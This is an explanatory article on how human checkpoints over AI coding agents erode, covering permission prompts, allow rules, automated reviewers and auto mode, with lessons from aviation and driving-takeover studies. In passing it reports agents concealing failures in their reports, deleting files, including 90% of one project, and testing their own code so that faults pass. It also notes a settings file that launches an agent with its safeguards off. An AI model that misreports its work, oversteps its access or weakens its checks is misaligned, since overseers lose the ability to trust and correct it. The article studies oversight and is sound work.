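# How people drop out of the oversight of AI agents, one small automation at a time

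## What does it mean for a person to be in an agent's oversight loop?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions with software tools over many steps. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent told to fix a bug in a program will open and search files, change some lines, run the program, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours. People supervise this work in various ways, and the arrangement is usually called "human in the loop".

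An agent works in a cycle of reading, deciding and acting. The model reads its context, which holds the instructions, the steps so far and the result of the latest action. It then writes the next step, typically the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as a command to run. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the context, and the model reads again. The cycle ends when the model reports that the job is finished, the agent reaches a limit on time or money, or somebody stops it.

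People can be involved before, during or after this cycle. A checkpoint is any point where a person or a program can stop the work to check it. A human relay is a person the work must pass through before the next step can happen. Someone who watches the agent's output and can stop it at any time provides a checkpoint but isn't a relay, because the agent continues whether or not anyone is watching.

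Suppose a company bills its customers every month, and the program that prepares the bills has become slow. The company gives an agent the job of speeding it up. In a cautious set-up the change passes through seven human relays:

1. **Choosing the task.** A manager picks the slow billing program from a list of complaints and describes what a fix should achieve.
2. **Approving the plan.** The agent reads the code and proposes an approach, which a developer accepts or amends.
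3. **Approving each command.** Before the agent edits a file or queries the customer database, a permission prompt appears, and the developer allows or refuses that one action.
4. **Reading the changed code.** A second developer compares the new lines with the old ones.
5. **Testing.** A tester runs the new program on sample accounts and checks the bills.
6. **Merging.** The developer in charge of the team's shared copy of the code admits the change to it.
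7. **Deploying.** An engineer installs the new version on the machines that produce real bills.

In a small team, one person may fill several of these places. Suppose the agent gained some of its speed by skipping customer records that lack a postcode. The sample accounts all have postcodes, so every test passes, and some customers never get a bill. This is a silent fault, an error that produces no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. Such faults are easy to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted 500 of them in software projects, five to a project, for *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Each fault changed behaviour described in the project's documents, but the existing tests still passed. In one illustration, a program was supposed to count only exact matches as correct, but it accepted answers with a similar meaning, which changed what its scores meant.

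Several of the seven people could catch the missing bills. The plan might mention the skipped records, or the second developer might remember that overseas customers often have no postcode. But whether anyone does depends on more than the number of people in the chain.

### Four things inside one phrase

The phrase "human in the loop" was used in several fields before it was applied to AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace one use to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, and another to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential action. A third comes from machine learning, where people's responses serve as training material. A developer who clicks "allow" may be doing all three at once. The phrase also doesn't distinguish between being present, being informed, being able to judge, and having the power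 to stop the work, though a person can meet some of these conditions without the others.

Presence is the easiest to arrange and document, but it guarantees very little. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted a classic method of keeping plant operators attentive, which was to make them log instrument readings. She observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

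To be informed, a person needs the facts that matter to the decision in a form they can take in. The developer at the third relay sees a request to edit a billing file, but the request may not show that the edit drops customers. The full record of the agent's work may contain that fact, but Mitchell and colleagues describe such records as dense, scattered across components and produced faster than people can meaningfully review them. They add that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures.

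Good information helps only if somebody uses it, which takes both knowledge and effort. In two experiments from 2008, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one experiment and 75% in the other followed it, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The readings that would have exposed the mistake were available, but most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked them properly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers also took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

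A person's power to stop the work depends on timing and rank as much as on having a stop button. A tester who discovers the missing bills after deployment can only report them. A junior developer may have a "refuse" option but find it hard to use when their manager wants the change live by the evening.

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a person's presence for the oversight of high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-trust the system, interpret its outputs, intervene and override it. They therefore need information, judgement and power. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little on whether a person can realistically do these things at each decision point. The complaint seems fair for an agent that reaches a decision point every few seconds.

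### Approval rate and catch rate

A weakness in any one condition limits what the others can achieve. In a made-up example, the reviewer receives the information that reveals the problem for 80% of faults and recognises the problem in half of those cases. Of the resulting refusals, 90% take effect before the damage is done. The checkpoint then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of the harmful actions or faults that reach it, and this share is called its catch rate.

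Companies rarely know this number. What they can read straight from their logs is the approval rate, the share of requests that people allow, and the rates measured for agents are high. A high rate looks damning to a critic and reassuring to a manager, and neither reading is justified. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 97 are harmless and three are harmful. Four reviewers might deal with them like this:

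| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses exactly the three harmful requests | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses three requests picked at random | 97% | 3% on average |
| Refuses 20 requests, including the three harmful ones | 80% | 100% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who picks at random have the same approval rate. In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer wrongly refuses, then

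approval rate = 1 − [*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*].

If *h* is 3% and reviewers never wrongly refuse a request, a reviewer who misses every harmful request approves 100% of requests, and one who catches them all approves 97%. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, the difference is a tenth of a percentage point. We can therefore learn less about a reviewer from the approval rate when harmful requests are rarer.

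To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to know which requests were harmful and have enough of them. Three is too few, because a reviewer who stops only half of all harmful requests will still stop all three one time in eight. A checkpoint that keeps approving requests with a catch rate close to zero is a rubber stamp, and its approval log alone can look the same as that of a good checkpoint with a well-behaved agent.

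### What automation leaves for people to do

The best-known explanation of why a capable person's catch rate would fall is Bainbridge's, which predates AI agents by four decades. Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers tended to see the human operator as unreliable and automated as much of the job as they could. The operator was left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which meant watching the automatic system and taking over when it went wrong.

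Taking over is the harder part of that job, and automation removes the practice that prepares operators for it. Bainbridge notes that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

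People who stop running a process by hand also lose their picture of its current state, even if they keep their long-term skills. That picture includes predictions and half-made decisions, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time. In the billing example, a developer who wrote the new code knows which shortcuts they considered and why they rejected them, while one who approved forty commands has to work this out afterward.

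Citing earlier laboratory work, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. That limit does not apply directly to permission prompts, where plenty happens and nearly all of it is harmless. Another of the paper's objections is more relevant. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

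Automatic control can also hide a failure by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

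Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying while working out what is wrong, whereas a software team can usually set aside an unfinished code change while it investigates. The team loses this advantage once the change is deployed, and benefits from it only if somebody notices a reason to wait.

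### Out of the loop

Bainbridge's paper was an argument with little measurement. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on its central claim. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision. The experiment compared different levels of human control, and at some point the expert system failed and participants had to decide without it. The researchers measured how long those decisions took and participants' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening, what it meant and what was likely to come next.

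People with low situation awareness tended to make slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control they had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including lapses of attention, excessive trust and changes in feedback. They thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who follow a decision understand the situation less well than people who make one. If they are right, a clearer display alone will not restore an approver's situation awareness.

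Researchers say a supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer know what the automation is doing well enough to step in. The wording can be confusing, because Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop performance. A developer who answers every permission prompt is the standard example of a "human in the loop", but is out of the loop in their sense.

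Automating only part of the task, an obvious remedy, can improve results in normal running but leave people less able to recover when the automation fails. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 students eliminated coloured boxes that moved towards a deadline at the centre of a screen, at ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. In normal running, they eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. When the automation failed, they recovered less well if it had taken them out of carrying out the task. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reported the same trade-off in a simulated chemical plant at Idaho National Laboratory, where more automation improved results in normal conditions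 but worsened people's awareness and handling of faults.

The evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no help or one of three aids for repairing faults in the simulated life-support system. Students had trouble going back to working by hand only after using the most automated aid, which did the entire repair once they had confirmed its diagnosis and plan. Over-reliance appeared with all three aids. Manzey and colleagues also discuss a 2002 experiment with the opposite result, in which people coped better after a breakdown if their aid had acted on its own unless they vetoed it. Those people had also spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. Differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make that result hard to interpret, but it suggests that what people do while the automation works may matter more than how much of the job they formally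 keep.

Much of the later evidence on taking back control comes from cars and uses a scale from the engineering society SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road for hazards the whole time. At level 3, the driver may do something else, such as read, but must be ready to take over when the car asks.

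## How do the human checkpoints disappear?

The SAE levels describe how much one driver still has to do. Airlines earlier had to decide how many people a partly automated aircraft needed, and they removed one job at a time. On a long flight in the late 1940s, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer might work alongside the two pilots. Airlines dropped the radio operator once pilots could talk to the ground by voice instead of Morse code. Inertial navigation, which calculates an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator on ocean routes from about 1970. The flight engineer watched the engines, fuel and electrical supply until the early 1980s, when the Boeing 767 and similar aircraft arrived with computers that monitored those systems and alerted the pilots to problems.

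Each removal shifted some of the work to a machine and the rest to the two pilots. Airline accident rates kept falling over these decades, so removing a person from a system does not by itself make it less safe.

Removing the second pilot, even for part of a flight, has proved harder. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research concluding that, with today's cockpits, nobody could show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot can fall ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice, and a colleague who wakes from deep sleep needs time to think clearly. Instruments could take over what the navigator and the engineer did, but part of the second pilot's job is to watch the first, and a pilot flying alone loses that cross-check.

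Uber's self-driving test cars used to carry two employees. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other monitored the software and logged events for the engineers. In late 2017, Uber removed the second employee and gave the logging to the person behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path, and the operator had been looking at a phone.

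In its 2019 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Cameras filmed the operators, but the company rarely looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found that removing the second operator had worsened the effects of this poor supervision. The second operator's official job was mostly to handle data, but they would probably also have noticed a colleague watching a phone. Uber returned to two operators after the crash.

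### Users and companies remove the permission prompt

Coding agents have gone through comparable changes much faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users started removing these prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. The comparison covers only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was an unusually heavy user. Part of the rise may come from differences in who keeps using the tool rather than from people changing their habits.

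A developer who doesn't want to skip every prompt can save an allow rule, a setting that approves a class of actions in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, including one that deletes files, so a rule for an interpreter looks narrower but permits practically the same things as a rule for any shell command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some time turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

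OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of internal users let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python". One settings file pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

The companies then changed the products. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview on 24 March 2026. In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. The mode became generally available on 10 July, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of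 its Claude apps on those plans the following week. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use special settings for US health data.

Developers can still choose to approve actions one by one. When they do, the prompt for a shell command often includes an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode, which removes the later prompts.

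OpenAI had added its own automated reviewer, Auto-review, in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and used to ask the user when it needed to do something outside. With Auto-review, another agent answers those requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person.

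OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the agent does have the same technical limits as before. But the person who used to see 720 requests now sees three, and so knows less about what the agent has been doing.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the default settings of six coding agents. With their built-in file tools, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode could change any file in the project folder without asking, and Cursor could also change files outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in VS Code asked for permission first.

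### Why each step looks reasonable

Answering a prompt takes time whether or not the person catches a problem. If a person took ten seconds over each of the 720 requests in OpenAI's example, they would spend two hours and refuse about seven of them. The agent would be idle while it waited, and the developer would have to keep interrupting other work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a team's shared code. Those customers may also differ from others in ways besides their settings, but fewer interruptions plausibly lead to more output.

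Most requests are also harmless, and people allow nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and figures the company published in August put the rate at 97%. An approval rate can't show whether people read the requests, but Anthropic had other reasons to suspect that they didn't. Users rejected only 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposed. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the gap shows that they engaged more with plans, not necessarily that they caught more of the dangerous ones. In a more direct test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did.

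Auto mode therefore looked like an improvement on what people were doing. It also restores some checking by suspending the broadest allow rules, so commands that a "python" rule would have let through go to the reviewer. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully. In a test on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the reviewer missed 17%.

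This way of comparing can lower the standard at each step. Frequent prompts lead people to click without reading, or to write allow rules. An automated reviewer then only has to do better than the clicking and the allow rules, which is much easier than matching the careful person the prompt was meant for. If people later stop reading the finished code too, the automated check that replaces them will be held to an equally low standard. None of these decisions is wrong given the one before it, but the company may never compare its final arrangement with the original.

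People also tend to take the absence of accidents as evidence of safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how NASA came to accept repeated damage to the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets before the loss of Challenger in 1986. In The Next Web's report on Amazon's doubts about human oversight, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, applies the idea to people who approve agents' actions. Brandwine compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day in an emergency room. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse's discipline slips, and eventually a real emergency goes unanswered.

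Experience is a poor guide to whether skipping review is safe. Suppose that one command in 10,000 would do serious damage. A developer who lets 2,000 commands through unread has about an 82% chance of seeing no such damage. Most people who take this shortcut will therefore conclude that it is safe, and they will tell their colleagues so.

### Removing the seven relays

In the billing example, seven human relays stood between the slow program and real customers. Suppose 100 faulty changes enter that chain, each as hard to notice as the one that skipped customers without a postcode. The manager who chooses the task catches none, because no code exists yet. Of the faults that reach them, the person who approves the plan catches 20%, the person who approves commands 10%, the person who reads the code 50%, the tester 40%, and the people who merge and deploy 10% each. These numbers are invented.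 Now suppose the company removes the relays one by one without replacing them.

| Latest relay removed | Faults that reach the tester | Faults that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 17 |
| Approving each command | 40 | 19 |
| Approving the plan | 50 | 24 |
| Reading the changed code | 100 | 49 |
| Testing | no tester | 81 |
| Merging | no tester | 90 |
| Deploying | no tester | 100 |

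The first two removals let seven more faults through, which a company might never notice. The third lets through about 24 more. Early removals seem to do little harm because the people further down the chain catch much of what the missing person would have caught. Dropping the plan approver lets through about five more faults here, but it would let through 20 more if nobody else were left. The tester now faces 100 faults instead of 36, with the same job description.

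The table assumes that the remaining people catch the same share as before. They probably catch a smaller share, because agents that no longer wait for approval produce more changes for them to check.

A company would normally replace each person with a program, and the result then depends on what the program checks for. An automated reviewer of commands checks for destruction, leaked data and actions that the user didn't ask for. An edit to the billing program is none of these. In auto mode, the edit doesn't reach the reviewer at all. Claude Code lets the agent change files inside the project folder because people can inspect those changes later through version control, which records each version of the code. The person who reads the code is therefore the main defence against the missing bills.

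Many developers seem to review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Relying on code review is sensible for faults that remain visible in the code, but it does nothing about a command that sent customer data elsewhere while the agent was working.

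Suppose the company next lets the agent start without an approved plan. A developer reviewing the plan might have seen "process complete records only" and asked what would happen to the incomplete ones. Now the code reader has to work out from the changed lines whether the agent skipped those records on purpose.

Then a program takes over the reading. OpenAI has an automated reviewer check every internal pull request, and reports that the reviewer has caught problems serious enough to stop a launch. Its developers accepted a modestly lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that raises too many. Such a program might well detect the skipped records, but to flag them as a problem it would need the information that overseas customers often have no postcode. If it lacks that information, the tester is the next person who might have it.

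When the agent also writes and runs the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both the code and the tests, and the developer who merges the change sees that every check passed. If a rule then automatically merges and installs any change that passes, the first people who could notice the mistake are the customers, who seldom complain about not receiving a bill. The accounts department may find the missing bills months later. Finally, the manager gives the agent the list of complaints and lets it choose its own tasks. At that point, nobody in the chain has said what the billing program is supposed to achieve, so it is hard even to call the missing bills a fault.

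Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that verification work moves when people stop supervising each step. Somebody must decide beforehand what the agent may touch, keep records while it runs, and check and repair the results afterwards. The billing example fits this account, except that the work can move to people who don't know they have inherited it. Shi and DiFranzo also warn that the agent may produce the evidence that it acted correctly, as when it tests its own code.

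They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which of these functions an outsider could find. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37. It was clear where the checkpoints were in six, whether whatever checks the results was independent in four, and how to recover from mistakes in two. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a company may have controls that it doesn't describe in public. Still, logs are evidently easier to find than any account of who stops the agent and when.

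### Damage that no later checkpoint can repair

A later checkpoint cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered 13 agents. Of these reports, 158 described actual harm, and the rest demonstrated an attack or pointed out a weakness.

User approval played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt left out information the user needed. For example, approving a request to run "setup.py" permits whatever the file contains, even though the request looks routine. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

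Among the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files outside the project, where a colleague reading the changed code would never look. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial).

The study can't show how often such damage happens, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people are more likely to write about a wiped disk than about a lost paragraph. It also doesn't show that automatic approval is more dangerous than clicking through prompts. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, and Claude Code users ran 20% to 40% of their sessions that way, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different products and periods. The recovery figures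 are more useful here because they undermine the assumption that somebody can always repair the damage afterwards. That assumption makes removing an early checkpoint look safe.

### Do experienced users oversee agents in a different way?

Anthropic's researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion from their data on experienced users, who approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. The researchers argue that a beginner who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. They take good oversight to mean being able to intervene when it matters, and argue that a law requiring approval of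 every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

Some of the engineers whom Vorwerck (2026) interviewed for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production* save their attention for the actions that would be hardest to undo or explain. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but approves each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking every action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. This is surely better than spreading attention evenly over hundreds of prompts, but Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and they may be more careful than most.

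Anthropic's internal figures also support the hopeful view. Between August and December 2025, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because they had less to correct. But the success rate comes from Claude's own classification of the sessions, which could count a session with an unnoticed fault as a success.

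The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it appears. A beginner's refusal of an action at a prompt doesn't count as an interruption, so some of the increase may be the same objections, now counted as interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often, even though they give agents far more freedom. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

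Human involvement also seems to be lower on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic regards both figures as upper bounds because its method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

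The February study also treated the agent's own questions as an important kind of oversight. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Auto mode, which didn't exist at the time of the study, now encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask. The interruption figures therefore describe people who had actively chosen to let the agent run, using a product that asked them more questions than auto mode does.

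Somebody also has to be there to watch and interrupt an agent. Sessions in auto mode run about nine times longer between interruptions than sessions under the old default, according to Vorwerck. Zhou described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready in the morning. No experienced user watched the agent during those seven hours, so Zhou could oversee only the finished work.

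## How long does a person need to take back control?

A developer who comes back in the morning to seven hours of an agent's work has to find out what it did before correcting it. A developer interrupted by the agent during another job has to do the same, though with less to read. Researchers have studied this kind of delay closely in cars, because carmakers need to know how much warning to give a driver when the automation reaches its limits.

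Takeover time is the delay between a request or critical event and the person's first deliberate control input. Whether it is short enough depends on the time budget, the time between that request or event and the moment when it is too late to act. If a car sounds an alarm eight seconds before it would hit a broken-down van, the driver has a time budget of eight seconds.

### What a driver does during a takeover

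Suppose the driver of that car is reading a message on a phone, as level 3 automation allows. The driver has to notice the alarm and look up. They then have to work out where the van is, how fast the car is approaching it and whether there is a gap in the next lane. Once they have decided whether to brake or change lanes, they have to put the phone down, move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals, and steer or brake.

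These stages overlap. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes physical, visual and cognitive processes that run in parallel, so the slowest sets the takeover time. A driver who is eating may decide to brake before finding somewhere to put the food, while another may have both hands on the wheel but still be working out what is wrong.

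Experiments usually measure takeover time up to the point when the driver has turned the wheel by more than two degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%. This doesn't include the time the driver still needs to see how the car responds and correct it.

### What changes the average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Most studies tested several conditions, and together they supplied 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that range reflects what the researchers asked people to do. In one study, drivers had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the study with the longest times, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

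Many studies also compared two conditions directly, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Averaged across studies, the differences were:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Large time budget instead of a small one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Visual task with free hands instead of no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
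| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | 1.41 seconds faster |
| An alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of the handheld device appeared in all of Zhang and colleagues' analyses. They cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than perceiving and thinking about the alert. Tasks that occupied only a driver's hearing or memory had no significant effect on the average time to take back control.

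The effect of practice suggests that real drivers would take longer than these averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the measured takeovers were not their first. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for six months is probably more like a participant on the first trial than on the fifth.

People who had more time to take over took longer to do so. McDonald and colleagues found that each additional second of time budget was associated with a takeover about 0.27 seconds later. A driver with ten more seconds would act about 2.7 seconds later but would still have 7.3 more seconds to spare. Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating a driver's ability to respond quickly from their motivation to do so. People who aren't in a hurry check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so takeover time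 partly measures how urgent the situation seemed.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It predicts the natural logarithm of the average takeover time. Their baseline is a car at level 3 or above with an audible alert, in an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider, whose driver is doing a visual task with free hands. The formula starts from a constant and adds a term for each of these conditions:

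ln(takeover time) = 1.0620 + 0.2850 (level 3 or above) − 0.2129 (audible alert) + 0.0975 (visual task) − 0.4658 (high urgency) = 0.7658

The predicted takeover time is *e* to the power 0.7658, or 2.15 seconds. A handheld device adds 0.2310 to the exponent, which multiplies the time by 1.26 and raises it to 2.71 seconds. Because the effect is a multiplier, the device adds more time when the baseline is longer. With low urgency, the baseline is 3.43 seconds and the device adds about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.56.

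These averages have two limitations. Studies generally left out drivers who never responded, the people a safety engineer most needs to know about. Simulators may also produce different times from real roads. A later review cites 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, that took an average of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than simulator participants who had a game to play.

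### Slow drivers and bad takeovers

Most experiments create an emergency, but an automated car will often return control for an ordinary reason, such as an approaching motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no time pressure. The drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Those reading the newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more.

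A time budget based on the average is too short for slower people. If ten drivers need 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.9, 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, their average is 2.72 seconds, the same as in the meta-analysis, but three of them need longer than that. Even a budget of four seconds would leave one driver without time to touch the controls. Real takeover times follow a similar pattern, with most people near the fast end and a few taking much longer.

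Takeover times also vary more between people when the average is longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation. Suppose a distraction doubles everyone's time in the imaginary group. The average rises by 2.72 seconds, but the slowest driver's time rises by 6.5 seconds, to 13. If a designer extended the time budget by only 2.72 seconds, that driver would be worse off than before.

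A fast takeover can also be a bad one. Drivers respond soonest when they have the least time, but McDonald and colleagues found that in those conditions they also brake and steer harder, wander more within the lane and crash more often. Takeover time is measured up to the first turn of the wheel, even if the driver is turning into a lane with a lorry in it. Eriksson and Stanton warn designers against applying the short time budgets used in emergency experiments to routine handovers. A driver who is rushed unnecessarily may swerve or brake harshly and endanger other people.

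Some alerts describe the hazard or suggest a manoeuvre, which might help people choose better. The studies that McDonald and colleagues reviewed had mixed results on whether these alerts save time, and one display slowed drivers down because it blocked their view of the road. But drivers who received such alerts generally made safer braking decisions.

Sometimes automation gives no alert because its sensors can't detect that it has failed. McDonald and colleagues found few studies that tested these silent failures directly. The closest measurement comes from a 2014 experiment in which the automation switched off after drivers had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Drivers took about 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and about 40 seconds to stabilise it fully, so they spent roughly 25 to 30 seconds driving without fully stable control. This is one study of a comparable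 situation, so the exact numbers deserve caution.

In the Uber crash in Tempe, 5.6 seconds passed between detection and impact, about twice the average takeover time in the simulator studies. But extra time does little to help an operator who doesn't know they need to take over.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how much time a car should give a driver to take back control. It divides this time budget into the takeover time, which ends at the driver's first input, and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre. The studies it compares recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the buffer was 6 seconds, more than two-thirds of the total.

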